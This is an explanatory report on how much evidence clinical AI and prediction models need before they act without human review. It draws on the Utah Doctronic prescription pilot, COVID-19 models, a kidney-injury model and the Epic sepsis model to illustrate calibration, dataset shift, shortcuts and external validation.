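# Evidence thresholds for granting autonomy to AI models trained on early or unrepresentative data

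## Prediction models, their measures and degrees of autonomy

A clinical prediction model is a formula or trained program that estimates the chance of an outcome, such as sepsis, from a person's data. *Clinical prediction models using machine learning in oncology* (Collins, Chester-Jones and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes diagnostic models, which estimate the chance that a patient has a condition now, from prognostic models, which estimate the chance that a patient will develop one within a set time. Developers traditionally wrote both as regression formulas, and now also train decision trees and neural networks. Most of these models leave the decision to a clinician. Some newer medical AI systems also carry out the decision, which raises the question of whether a system that has done well on the data available so far may act without a person checking each case.

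Since January 2026, residents of the US state of Utah have been able to renew some prescriptions through Doctronic, an AI chatbot, under an agreement that temporarily relaxes state rules. At first, physicians reviewed every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, pilots of this kind leave the supervised stage "on evidence, not on schedule", and a large part of the evidence is how often the reviewing clinicians agree with the system. By July the company expected to fully automate renewals soon, as ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported, while 11 members of the state's medical licensing board had already written to ask for a halt. Neither side could cite a settled rule, and *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* (2026) finds that existing governance frameworks do not clearly define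 how human oversight should change with the degree of autonomy.

### From patient record to alert

Suppose a hospital wants early warning of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. This example is simpler than any working system. Developers collect the records of past patients and mark which of them had sepsis. Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Algorithm to Bedside* that developers can define sepsis by diagnostic codes, surveillance criteria, clinicians' notes or the treatment given, and that each choice yields a different model.

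The developers then choose predictors, meaning facts that the record will contain at the moment of prediction, and fit a formula to them. Suppose they choose two: a heart rate above 100, and a raised level of lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. Logistic regression, the usual method for a yes-or-no outcome, might give

log-odds of sepsis = −4.6 + 1.6 × (fast heart rate) + 1.9 × (raised lactate)

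where each bracket counts as 1 if the finding is present and 0 if it is absent. The risk is then 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds)). A patient with neither finding has a risk of about 1%. A fast heart rate alone brings it to 5%, and both findings together bring the log-odds to −1.1 and the risk to 25%. A neural network replaces this sum with a far more flexible function, and typically needs more data to fit it. Before release, the developers test the model on records from the same source that they kept out of the fitting, a step known as internal validation.

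On the ward, the software recalculates a patient's estimated risk whenever a new result enters the record and compares it with a threshold the hospital has chosen, say 10%. If a high lactate result raises the estimated risk from 5% to 25%, the software pages a nurse. If nobody ordered the lactate test and the software treats the missing result as normal, the estimate stays at 5% and the software doesn't page anyone. Collins and colleagues therefore want developers to decide, before they build the model, how to handle missing values when it is in use.

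Abdelqader and colleagues begin with a nurse who answers a page, the third such alert of the shift, and finds a patient who has no fever and looks well. Alerts of this kind are now common. A sepsis model from the record-software company Epic, for example, has run in hundreds of US hospitals. In all such systems, no treatment starts until a clinician decides on it.

### Five measures on 1,000 patients

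How good such a model is depends on the measure. The table below divides 1,000 invented patients into three groups by risk. Two models sort the patients into the same three groups but differ in the risks they assign to the groups.

| Group | Patients | Had sepsis | No sepsis | Risk from model A | Risk from model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 500 | 5 | 495 | 1% | 2% |
| Middle | 400 | 20 | 380 | 5% | 10% |
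| High | 100 | 25 | 75 | 25% | 50% |
| All | 1,000 | 50 | 950 | 5% on average | 10% on average |

With an alert threshold of 10%, model A sets off an alert for the high group only.

- **Sensitivity** is the share of patients with the outcome for whom the alert goes off: 25 of 50, or 50%.
- **Specificity** is the share of patients without the outcome for whom it stays silent: 875 of 950, or 92%.
- **Positive predictive value** is the share of alerts that are right: 25 of 100, or 25%.

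Positive predictive value matters most to the nurse, and it depends heavily on how common the condition is. If only 10 patients in 1,000 had sepsis and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, about 5 of 83 alerts (6%) would be right.

All three measures change when the hospital moves the threshold, but the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, also called the C-statistic) does not, because it measures only ranking, or discrimination. *Meta-analysis of prediction model performance across multiple studies* defines it by pairing every patient who had the outcome with every patient who did not. The AUC is the share of pairs in which the patient with the outcome had the higher predicted risk. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The table gives 50 × 950 = 47,500 pairs. Model A orders 31,775 of them correctly and ties on 11,950. Counting each tie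 as half a correct pair gives an AUC of 0.79.

Calibration is the agreement between predicted and observed risk. Model A is well calibrated. Of the 400 patients to whom it gives a 5% risk, 20 (5%) had sepsis. Model B doubles every risk. Doubling leaves the order of the patients unchanged, so model B's AUC is also 0.79, and a study that reported only the AUC would not distinguish the two models. But doubling raises the middle group to the 10% alert threshold, so model B produces 500 alerts where model A produces 100. The 400 extra alerts catch 20 more cases of sepsis and add 380 false alarms. A third model that divided each of model A's risks by five would also have an AUC of 0.79 but would never trigger an alert.

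Real models can have a good AUC and still be poorly calibrated. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two formulas that British doctors used to estimate the ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke, both tested on 2 million patients. QRISK2 had an AUC of 0.771 and good calibration. NICE Framingham had a slightly better AUC, 0.776, but overestimated risk. At the usual treatment threshold of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and NICE Framingham would select 206. Choosing by AUC would therefore have meant treating nearly twice as many men, based on overestimated risks. *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence* (2026) reports five models for deep vein thrombosis with AUCs between 0.81 and 0.84. Two of the five were clearly miscalibrated, one too high and the other too low in parts of the range.

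Tests of calibration vary in strictness. The loosest compares the average predicted risk with the overall rate of the outcome. Model B fails it because its average predicted risk is 10% and the actual rate is 5%. A model can pass this test and still give risks that are too extreme, too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk ones. The calibration slope then falls below its target of 1. A stricter test compares predicted with observed risk along the whole range, which takes many patients. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 with the outcome and 200 without, so at the table's 5% outcome rate a hospital would need about 4,000 patients. That may be part of the reason researchers so often skip it. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a 2026 review of risk scores in heart surgery, reports that studies of machine-learning models omit calibration more often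 than any other performance measure.

A doctor can discount a predicted risk of 50% if the patient is plainly well. When software orders treatment once the predicted risk reaches a threshold, nobody makes that check, so a calibration error leads directly to wrong treatment.

### Four steps of autonomy

Autonomy here means how far a system's output takes effect without a person first reviewing the case. It rises in four steps: the system informs, recommends, acts under supervision, or acts alone. In 2026, PHTI, a US institute that assesses health technology, illustrated nearly the same steps with the treatment of high blood pressure. The last column of the table adds what is lost at each step.

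| Step | Blood-pressure example | What the step removes |
|---|---|---|
| Informs | A device displays the trend in a patient's readings, and the clinician decides whether to change the medicine | Little: the clinician still has to form a judgement |
| Recommends | Software proposes a change of dose, and the clinician must approve it | The clinician's own first judgement, made before seeing an answer |
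| Acts under supervision | Software tells the patient to change the dose under an approved algorithm, and clinicians step in only if a reading crosses a safety threshold | The reviewer who saw each case before anything happened |
| Acts alone | Software starts and adjusts prescriptions without clinician oversight | The supervisor as well |

PHTI placed most products on the market at the first two steps and called the last one hypothetical. Regulators and professions have their own scales, with more or fewer steps. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* (2026) also separates software that marks up an X-ray from software that proposes a treatment and waits for approval. Greater autonomy is appealing because clinicians' time for approving every dose is scarce. Nearly half of US adults have high blood pressure, only about one in four of them has it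 under control, and PHTI argues that current ways of delivering care lack the capacity for the continuous attention that control requires.

Human review also catches errors before they cause harm. If a system gets 30 cases in 1,000 wrong and a reviewer catches 24 of them, six errors reach patients. Without the reviewer, all 30 would, five times as many, even though the system is unchanged. A good safety record under full review therefore reflects both the system and the reviewer. About three months into the Doctronic pilot, the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page recorded no serious safety incidents, but a licensed practitioner was still authorising every request. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), an article on a physician's blog, later relayed figures that the company had given the state. The AI completed fewer than 600 of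 2,317 requests from January to September. Among the renewals that physicians reviewed, there were 13 with safety concerns where both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI. The article does not give the number reviewed, so the error rate is unknown. The company reports 97% agreement with doctors and no adverse events. Both could be true, and the absence of adverse events may be partly due to the physicians who disagreed with the AI.

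A reviewer can also bring in facts that the system lacks. The head of Utah's medical licensing board said that when he sees patients after six months, he often finds that their history or situation has changed. Some medicines on Doctronic's list need blood tests for safe use, but researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, quoted by Nonalgorithmic, found no public evidence that the system could access laboratory results. This weakens supervision by exception, in which the software passes difficult cases to a person, because the software must first identify a case as difficult. If the warning sign is in a blood test result that the software never receives, it will renew the prescription without flagging the case.

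Some human reviewers have a formal role but do not provide an effective check. Abdelqader and colleagues describe automation bias, the tendency of clinicians to defer to an algorithm even when their own judgement would have been right. In mammography experiments, wrong AI suggestions swayed radiologists at every level of experience, and the inexperienced most. A system that officially only recommends can therefore have more autonomy in practice than its label suggests. Utah's draft law of November 2026, which has its own three classes of clinical AI, tries to define meaningful review. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) explains that a licensed provider must evaluate the particular output for the particular patient before it reaches that patient, and must have the authority to change or reject it. The draft does not count checking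 a sample, checking afterwards, or merely confirming that the system ran or that a form is complete. It also excludes letting the output go ahead unless a clinician stops it, and assigning the review to a clinician with too many outputs, too little time or too little information.

By that definition, the most important line on the ladder is between recommending and acting under supervision. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes an acne treatment pilot that is planned to cross this line after 100 patients. A physician approves each prescription for those first 100. For the next 500, the system issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them daily. After that, physicians check a weekly sample. From the 101st patient on, physicians can therefore catch a mistake only after the prescription has been issued.

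### Early and unrepresentative data

Whether it is safe to cross that line depends on the data behind the good results. Early data come from the first phase of a disease, product or practice, such as the first weeks of an epidemic, the first customers of an app, or the first months of a new treatment, before doctors have settled how to use it. Unrepresentative data come from people or settings unlike those the system will serve. Collins and colleagues give the example of a model meant for China but trained on American records. They also warn against reusing data collected for another purpose just because they are convenient, since such data may not match today's patients.

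The two faults often occur together, but either can occur alone. Ten-year-old records from the hospital where a model will be used are out of date, though they describe the right place, and last month's records from a university hospital may still be a poor guide to a rural clinic. Whether a dataset is representative depends on what it is used for. The university hospital's records, for example, represent that hospital's own patients well.

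Data can be representative even when the outcome is rare, though people sometimes confuse rarity with unrepresentativeness. The table of 1,000 patients has 19 without sepsis for every one with it, and if the ward has the same ratio, the data represent it. Some developers "correct" such an imbalance by duplicating or inventing cases until there are as many patients with the outcome as without. Collins and colleagues advise against this because it distorts the data. Balancing the table by duplicating its sepsis cases would multiply the odds of sepsis in each of the three groups by 19, and a model fitted to the result would give them risks of about 16%, 50% and 86%. The average predicted risk for the 1,000 real patients would be about 37%, while the true figure is 5%.

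The results of a supervised pilot are also early data, almost by definition. Doctronic's original agreement let the pilot advance once it had filled 250 prescriptions in total. The pilot covers about 190 medicines, for conditions from asthma to high cholesterol, so a run of blood-pressure renewals could in principle have qualified the system to act autonomously on medicines that reviewers had barely seen it handle. The state has since changed the rule so that each group of medicines must reach 250 prescriptions separately.

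## What early or unrepresentative training data does to a model

Statisticians use the term dataset shift for any difference between a model's training data and the data it is used on. The mix of patients may differ, the outcome may be more or less common, or the relation between signs and outcome may have changed. Training data can also contain a proxy label or a shortcut from the start. The table illustrates all five faults with the sepsis alert.

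| Fault | What goes wrong | In a sepsis alert |
|---|---|---|
| Different mix of patients | Some kinds of patient are more common than in the training data, though a given set of signs still means the same risk | A model from a general ward goes to a ward where most patients are over 80 |
| Different frequency of the outcome | The disease is rarer or more common, though sick and well patients still show the same signs | One patient in 50 has sepsis instead of one in five |
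| Changed relation | A sign no longer means what it meant | On a heart ward, drugs that slow the pulse keep septic patients below 100 beats a minute |
| Proxy label | The recorded outcome stands in for the one that matters | Developers count everyone who received antibiotics as septic |
| Shortcut | A feature predicts the outcome only in the training source | One hospital's emergency team uses its own blood analyser, and the analyser's code in the record predicts sepsis |

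Let x be a patient's findings and y the outcome. The data in any hospital follow a joint distribution p(x, y), which equals p(x) × p(y | x) and also p(y) × p(x | y). A different mix of patients changes p(x) but not p(y | x), the risk that goes with each set of findings. A formula that had those risks exactly right would stay right for every patient, but real formulas are approximate, and they are least accurate for the kinds of patient their developers had few records of. In a ward full of such patients, the average error is therefore larger than it was on the training data. A different frequency of the outcome changes p(y) but not p(x | y), so every true risk moves in the same direction. When the relation between findings and outcome changes, neither conditional distribution carries over. The model may then rank patients in the wrong order, and adjusting the overall level of risk can't fix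 that.

A proxy label replaces y with something else. Abdelqader and colleagues describe an algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. Its developers trained it to predict future costs as a stand-in for future need. Black patients had cost less than other equally ill patients, largely because they had less access to care, so the algorithm picked too few of them, and could have done so even if it had predicted costs perfectly.

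Shortcuts and changed relations can look alike from outside the model, because in both cases a feature stops predicting the outcome when the model is used in a new setting. For example, a fast pulse is a real sign of infection but a weaker one on some wards, while a blood analyser's code is a shortcut that has nothing to do with infection anywhere.

Hospitals usually differ in several of these ways at once. Song, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-site transportability of an explainable artificial intelligence model for acute kidney injury*, built a model in one US health system to predict acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, and tested it in five others. Patients in three of the five were older. All five had lower overall rates of kidney injury, but three had higher rates of the moderate and severe forms. They attributed the loss of performance between sites to differences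 in the risk factors themselves, which is a change in the relation between predictors and outcome.

### The same test where the disease is rarer

A change in how common a disease is can make a test's positive results less reliable, even if its sensitivity and specificity stay the same. In a clinic where 20% of 1,000 people have the disease, a test with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% flags 160 of the 200 who are ill and 80 of the 800 who are well. Its positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who are ill, is 160 in 240, or 67%. In a population where 2% of 1,000 people have the disease, the same test flags 16 of the 20 who are ill and 98 of the 980 who are well, so its positive predictive value drops to 16 in 114, or 14%.

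The general formula, with π for the share of people who have the disease, is

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × π) / (sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π))

A positive result is eight times as likely in an ill person as in a well one (80% against 10%), so it multiplies the odds of disease by eight wherever the test is used. In the clinic the odds rise from 1:4 to 2:1, but in the wider population they rise only from 1:49 to 8:49. For a positive result there to mean a 67% chance of disease, as it does in the clinic, the test would need a specificity of about 99.2%.

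If only the disease's frequency has changed, the model is easy to correct. For a logistic formula like the one for sepsis, lowering the constant by about 2.5 adjusts the predicted risks for a drop in frequency from 20% to 2%. But the hospital has to know the new frequency, and frequency seldom changes alone. Where a disease is rarer, cases are often milder too, and a test that catches 80% of severe cases may catch a smaller share of mild ones.

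### COVID-19 models from the first year

In early 2020, researchers rushed to build prediction models for COVID-19 before anyone had good data on it. Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19*, reviewed these models as they appeared and updated the review four times, most recently in 2022. The final version covers 731 entries, each a new model or a test of an existing one, from studies found up to February 2021. Testing for the virus was widely available by then, so the reviewers concentrated on the 606 entries about prognosis. They rated the risk of bias as high for 545 of them, unclear for 32 and low for 29. Risk of bias here means the risk that flaws in a study make a model look better than it is.

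The most common flaw, found in 408 of the 606, was a sample that was too small. The median development study had 414 patients, 74 of whom had the outcome. With so little data, a flexible method easily overfits, meaning that it fits coincidences. The researchers measured performance incompletely or with unsuitable statistics in 338 cases, provided a calibration plot in only 156, and handled missing data badly in 290.

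Some flaws are specific to an epidemic's early months. Several studies left out patients who had neither recovered nor died when data collection stopped. Suppose a hospital has admitted 100 patients by then, and 10 have died, 30 have gone home and 60 are still in hospital. Without the 60, the death rate appears to be 25%. If six of them die later, the true rate is 16%. Death rates among hospital patients ranged from 8% to 46% across the studies, partly because of unfinished follow-up and partly because of differences in who was admitted and how doctors treated them. Other researchers had no COVID-19 outcomes to learn from, so eight of the 13 models meant for the general population predicted proxies, such as hospital admission for influenza or other pneumonias.

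Unrepresentative patients were a smaller problem than poor statistical analysis. Wynants and colleagues rated 107 entries (18%) at high risk of bias because of how researchers had chosen participants, and 530 (87%) because of the statistical analysis. In 151 cases only the analysis fell short, so better statistics on the same patients would have helped. The COVID-19 record therefore partly reflects haste. It also reflects the limits of early data, because early samples are usually small, and careless analysis is more likely to mislead when samples are small.

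Researchers at Cambridge and Manchester found 2,212 studies of models for detecting COVID-19 in chest images, published between January and early October 2020, and kept 62 after checking their quality. Healthcare in Europe reported that none of the 62 models was fit for clinical use. One problem was the use of children's X-rays as the examples without COVID-19. Children rarely caught the disease, so a network could score well by telling children from adults. VentureBeat described another problem, a "Frankenstein" dataset assembled from other datasets and containing duplicate images. The same image may then appear in both training and testing, so a network can score well by memorizing it. Only about one model in five came with shared code, so outsiders could seldom check the results.

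Early results could be a poor guide to later performance, even within a single institution. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, describe a network that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with an AUC of 0.76 in data from the pandemic's first year. Its AUC was 0.67 on a second set from the same institution, which ran to January 2022. The two collection periods overlapped, so time may not fully explain the difference.

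A few models did hold up. Wynants and colleagues named eight with adequate performance in a study at low risk of bias:

- four QCovid models, which estimate the risk of hospital admission and death in the UK population, separately for men and women
- the PRIEST score for emergency departments
- three models for patients already in hospital: Carr's model, Xie's model and the ISARIC 4C Deterioration model

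PRIEST and Carr's model both add information such as age to an early warning score that British hospitals already used. That probably helped, since the reviewers note that extending an existing model takes less data than building a new one and usually gives more robust results. All eight models still needed to be used with care, because later tests in other places and periods showed that their risk estimates could become miscalibrated.

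A related model, the 4C Mortality Score, is missing from that list, but *A Systematic Review of Predictor Composition, Outcomes, Risk of Bias, and Validation* recommends only this score out of the 49 it examined in depth. In *Development and external validation of prognostic models for COVID-19*, the score had an AUC of 0.753 in a separate group of hospital patients, close to the 0.767 of its original validation. Its developers had more than 40 patients with the outcome for every predictor they considered, according to *Prognostic models in COVID-19 infection that predict severity*. At that generous ratio, the median study in the review by Wynants and colleagues, in which 74 patients had the outcome, had enough data for only one predictor.

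*Validation of prognostic models predicting mortality or ICU admission* started with 144 models for hospital patients to test on data from low- and middle-income countries, but only four were left after exclusions. It first dropped 35 for a high risk of bias, then another 94 because the local records lacked predictors the models needed, such as scans or blood values. It excluded 11 more because their published formulas were incomplete.

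### Kidney injury in women, from data on veterans

A large dataset can still be unrepresentative. In 2019, DeepMind, Google's AI subsidiary, and the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) announced a model that predicted acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead, with an AUC of 0.92. It used the records of 703,782 patients, of whom 6.38% were women, according to Fierce Biotech's *'Troubling' study finds Google's kidney disease-predicting AI performs worse in women*. The developers acknowledged at the time that the model did worse for women. It caught 44.8% of episodes in women and 56.0% in men. The figure for all patients was 55.8%, almost the same as the men's, because so few of the patients were women.

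The data for DeepMind's model included about 45,000 women (6.38% of 703,782 patients), over a hundred times the median COVID-19 sample, so a shortage of women may not explain the result. Cao (2024), in *Development and Validation of Transportable, Clinically Applicable and Scalable Machine Learning Models*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Michigan, describes a 2022 study that tested this explanation. DeepMind's model wasn't public, and the VA's computers lacked the processors for training neural networks efficiently, so Cao's team rebuilt a simpler version that the original developers had also tried, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Every six hours, it estimated each patient's risk of kidney injury over the next 48 hours. The team trained it on 278,813 VA patients from 118 hospitals, then tested it on 165,359 admissions to the University of Michigan's hospital,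 where the sexes were more evenly balanced.

The rebuilt model did worse for women in both places. For the most severe stage of injury, Fierce Biotech reports AUCs of about 0.84 for men and 0.71 for women. This means that, given one patient who reaches that stage and one who doesn't, the model ranks the wrong patient as higher risk about 16% of the time for men and 29% for women.

The team then continued training the model on Michigan patients, increasing it from 160 trees to 170, according to the University of Michigan's *An AI model predicting acute kidney injury works*. This largely closed the performance gap between men and women at Michigan but slightly widened it among veterans, to about 0.83 for men and 0.69 for women. When the researchers matched women at Michigan to women in the VA data with similar characteristics, the model still performed differently in the two groups.

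Neither a shortage of women nor differences in the characteristics the team could match therefore explains the whole gap. The researchers suspect that VA doctors treat women differently from men. If, for example, doctors ordered blood tests later in the course of an illness for women, the model would err because the relation between record entries and illness differs by sex. The researchers did not show this directly. They also tested a reconstruction of DeepMind's network, so their figures can't be assumed to hold for the original, which the VA had not put into routine use.

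### Shortcuts in X-rays

Image networks are especially prone to shortcuts because no developer chooses their predictors. The network receives the whole image, including traces of the machine, its settings and any marks staff have added. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied this problem using 158,323 chest X-rays from three institutions, including 112,120 from the US National Institutes of Health. They trained networks on different combinations of these sources, then tested them on new images from the same sources and images from elsewhere. Performance varied from site to site. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, cite the study as evidence that a good test score can depend on contextual cues that don't support how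 people interpret the score.

An invented example shows how well a network can score using such a cue alone. Suppose a test set holds 1,000 X-rays from a hospital where 30% of patients have pneumonia and 1,000 from one where 2% do. A network that recognises only which hospital an image came from, and gives the higher risk to every image from the hospital with more pneumonia, has an AUC of 0.76. Within either hospital its AUC is 0.5, no better than chance. Internal validation would not expose this because, as Mukundan and colleagues point out, randomly dividing one dataset into training and test parts can leave the same artefact in both.

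COVID-19 researchers often took images of infected patients from one collection and images of everyone else from another. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* reports that models built this way got most of their performance from shortcuts. An early update of the review by Wynants and colleagues lists one model that had an AUC of 0.996 on an external test where the patients with COVID-19 were from China and those without it were from the United States. A network that could only tell Chinese scans from American ones would have done about as well on that test.

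Testing at a new hospital does not always catch a shortcut, because the same shortcut may work there. If staff at both the training hospital and the test hospital use a portable X-ray machine for patients too ill to leave their beds, the look of a portable image predicts serious disease at both. A model that relies on that look can pass both tests and still underestimate the risk for a sick patient who walked to the X-ray room.

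### What more data can repair

More data reduces chance error, but it does not correct a model trained to predict the wrong outcome. A risk of 20% estimated from 400 patients has a margin of error of about four percentage points either way, and from 40,000 patients about 0.4. In the COVID-19 review, models for patients with the disease were trained on a median of 397 people, and 69% had samples too small for the analysis. The general-population models were trained on a median of more than 1.6 million people, and only one of the 13 had too small a sample. Yet 62% of these larger studies had a high risk of bias in how they defined the outcome, compared with 17% of the smaller ones, because so many had used other lung diseases as a proxy for COVID-19.

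More data can also correct for a different mix of patients, provided the new records come from the kinds of patients who were missing. When the outcome's frequency or its relation to the predictors differs, records from the place of use matter more than additional records from the original source. The QCovid models underestimated risk for people at high risk until researchers recalibrated them. Adding ten decision trees fitted to Michigan patients improved the kidney model's performance at Michigan, but not for women at the VA.

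Proxy labels resist volume altogether, and Mukundan and colleagues give the reason in a short formula. Let o be everything in the records and z the hidden fact that matters, such as whether a person was infected. Any account of how the two are linked has the form

p(o, z) = p(o) × q(z | o)

More records give a more precise estimate of p(o), the distribution of recorded observations, but no information about q, the process that determines what gets recorded. Contradictory accounts of z, the underlying state, can therefore fit the same records equally well. For example, a town that records 100 infections a week may have 1,000 and detect a tenth of them, or have 200 and detect half. More years of the same counts wouldn't show which is true, but testing a random sample of residents, whether or not they felt ill, would.

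Training data can be less accurate for some groups than for others. Abdelqader and colleagues report that pulse oximeters, the finger clips that estimate oxygen in the blood, miss dangerously low levels three times as often in Black patients as in white ones. They also report that the dermatologists who label training images are less accurate on dark skin. More photographs of dark skin would help a model trained on too few, but some of the new labels would also be wrong.

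Mukundan and colleagues accept that a label can be sound, and give detecting diabetic eye disease as an example. The damage is visible in a photograph of the retina, and specialists can grade it. Adding carefully graded photographs therefore brings a model closer to the right answer, though its use in a particular clinic still needs testing.

Shortcuts can also persist as a dataset grows. A larger collection from the same hospitals contains the same cues, and merging collections may add new ones, as it did with the COVID-19 images. The remedy is to collect images the way the eventual users will, although *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* finds that shortcuts can arise even then.

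There is a stronger case for using more capable models than for simply collecting more data. *Deep learning models for acute kidney injury prediction* (2026) compared three neural networks with two simpler models, all trained on patients from one hospital and tested on two outside datasets. On the outside data, the networks reached AUCs of 0.956 to 0.963, while the simpler models reached only 0.630 to 0.686. So a model can still perform well at a new hospital, and a more flexible model may perform much better there than a simpler one. This gives some hope for medical foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks. But flexibility does not correct labels that measure the wrong thing, so the problem of proxies applies to foundation models too.

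In that study, the model with the best AUC was less usable than one with a lower AUC. In a simulation of continuous monitoring, with a new prediction every 12 hours, staff using the network with an AUC of 0.961 would have had to check between 18 and 564 patients for each true case. With another network, which had an AUC of 0.924, they would have had to check about two.

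## External validation: testing a model in other places

External validation tests an unchanged model on people from a different place than its training data. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes internal validation as mainly a check for overfitting and external validation as a check for transportability, meaning whether the model's performance holds up in a new place.

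A model that performs well at one new hospital may still perform poorly at another, so a hospital deciding whether to use it has to test it on its own patients. Van Calster and colleagues recommend this local validation before any use. Validation at even one other site is uncommon. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* (Lee, In and colleagues, 2026) found it in only 9 of 59 publications.

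### Why performance usually drops

When researchers tested 104 models for cardiovascular disease on outside data, the median AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.64. Van Calster and colleagues attribute about a third of that loss to the patients in the outside data, who came from clinical trials and were more alike than those used to develop the models. Adjusting for this raised the median to 0.68.

Patients who resemble each other are harder to rank by risk, so a model's AUC can fall at a new site even if every risk it gives is correct. Model A, from the table of 1,000 invented patients, had an AUC of 0.79. Suppose a specialist hospital admits only the middle and high groups, leaving out the 500 low-risk patients. Model A's risks of 5% and 25% are still exactly right for these patients, but its AUC falls to 0.70 because the easy comparisons with low-risk patients are gone. An AUC can also rise at a new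 site if many of the patients there are obviously well.

The rest of the drop comes from the faults described in the previous section and from differences in measurement. Van Calster and colleagues cite a study of 2,407 women with ovarian tumours, examined by 40 clinicians in 19 hospitals. Depending on the clinician, between 0 and about 20% of patients were recorded as using hormonal therapy. Clinicians who recorded high rates had asked more thoroughly, and clinicians also disagreed about what counted as hormonal therapy. A model that uses this predictor therefore receives different information from each clinician. More careful measurement at the new hospital may even worsen the model's performance, because its weights were fitted to careless measurements.

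### Recalibrating and retraining

If a model's risks are too high or too low at a new hospital, recalibration may be enough. It keeps the model and adjusts the risks that come out of it. For a logistic model, the hospital uses its own patients to fit two numbers, a and b:

corrected log-odds = a + b × original log-odds

Changing a moves every risk in the same direction, while a value of b below 1 pulls extreme risks towards the middle. Model B predicted double the true risks of 1%, 5% and 25%. Setting a to −0.91 and leaving b at 1 corrects the average risk and gives about 0.8%, 4.3% and 29%. Fitting both numbers (a = −1.08, b = 0.87) gives about 1%, 5% and 25%. Neither correction changes the AUC of 0.79.

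Retraining goes further and fits the predictors' weights to local records, either from scratch or by continuing the original training, as Cao's team did when it added ten trees to the kidney model. This can change the order in which the model ranks patients, so it can raise the AUC. It needs much more data than recalibration, which estimates only two numbers. It also produces a new model, so the old model's test results no longer apply.

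Hospitals can also move the alert threshold, which doesn't change the predicted risks or how the model ranks patients. Much of the argument over the Epic sepsis model was about which of these adjustments could have fixed it.

### The Epic sepsis model in Michigan

Epic built the first version of its model from about 405,000 patient encounters in three health systems and reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 in its information sheet. In 2021, researchers at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, published an independent test using the records of 27,697 patients, who had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 7%. The model's AUC in this test was 0.63, according to *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, from the university's health policy institute (IHPI).

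The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, and Michigan set the alert threshold at 6. At that threshold, it flagged 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis (67%). Only 843 of the flagged stays (12%) involved sepsis, so staff would have to check about eight patients to find one case. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that staff would have to check 109 patients per case if they went back to the patient at every score above 6 to look for sepsis developing within the next four hours.

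Software that ordered antibiotics at the same threshold, with nobody reviewing the order, would have done so in 6,128 stays without sepsis.

Epic disputed the findings in a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company argued that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to flag more patients, and had skipped the tuning that hospitals need to do before real use. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms but missed more than two-thirds of the cases, and the threshold the researchers used, a score of 6, was within the range Epic recommended. The choice of threshold also can't explain the AUC, which doesn't depend on it.

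Epic also pointed out that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. These were the patients with sepsis whom the model flagged and who did not get antibiotics in time. Counting them is reasonable, because an alert adds little once treatment has begun. Healthcare Innovation reports that 60% of the 1,709 patients the model missed got timely antibiotics anyway, which leaves about 680 who had neither an alert nor timely treatment. So the model flagged roughly one in five of the patients who most needed an alert, and it flagged 38 stays for each one it found.

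TechTarget's *Data Questions Sepsis Prediction Models, Predictive Analytics* quotes an Epic spokesperson as saying that hospital administrators could see the model's full formula and accuracy figures. This access makes local validation possible, but someone at the hospital still has to do it.

### What counts as sepsis, and from when

Epic and the Michigan researchers also defined sepsis differently. Epic's developers counted a patient as septic if the hospital had billed for sepsis, and dated the onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The Michigan team used criteria close to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which are based on signs of infection and organ failure in the patient's record. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong in itself, but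 he objected that billing practice varies between hospitals and that a model trained on Epic's definition learns to predict which cases clinicians will recognise as sepsis, and when.

That makes Epic's outcome a proxy label, but the alternatives have problems too. Sepsis-3, a consensus definition common in research, dates sepsis from a combination of suspected infection and organ dysfunction. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a study in which 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. A model can therefore predict Sepsis-3 several hours ahead and still alert clinicians after they would have started antibiotics.

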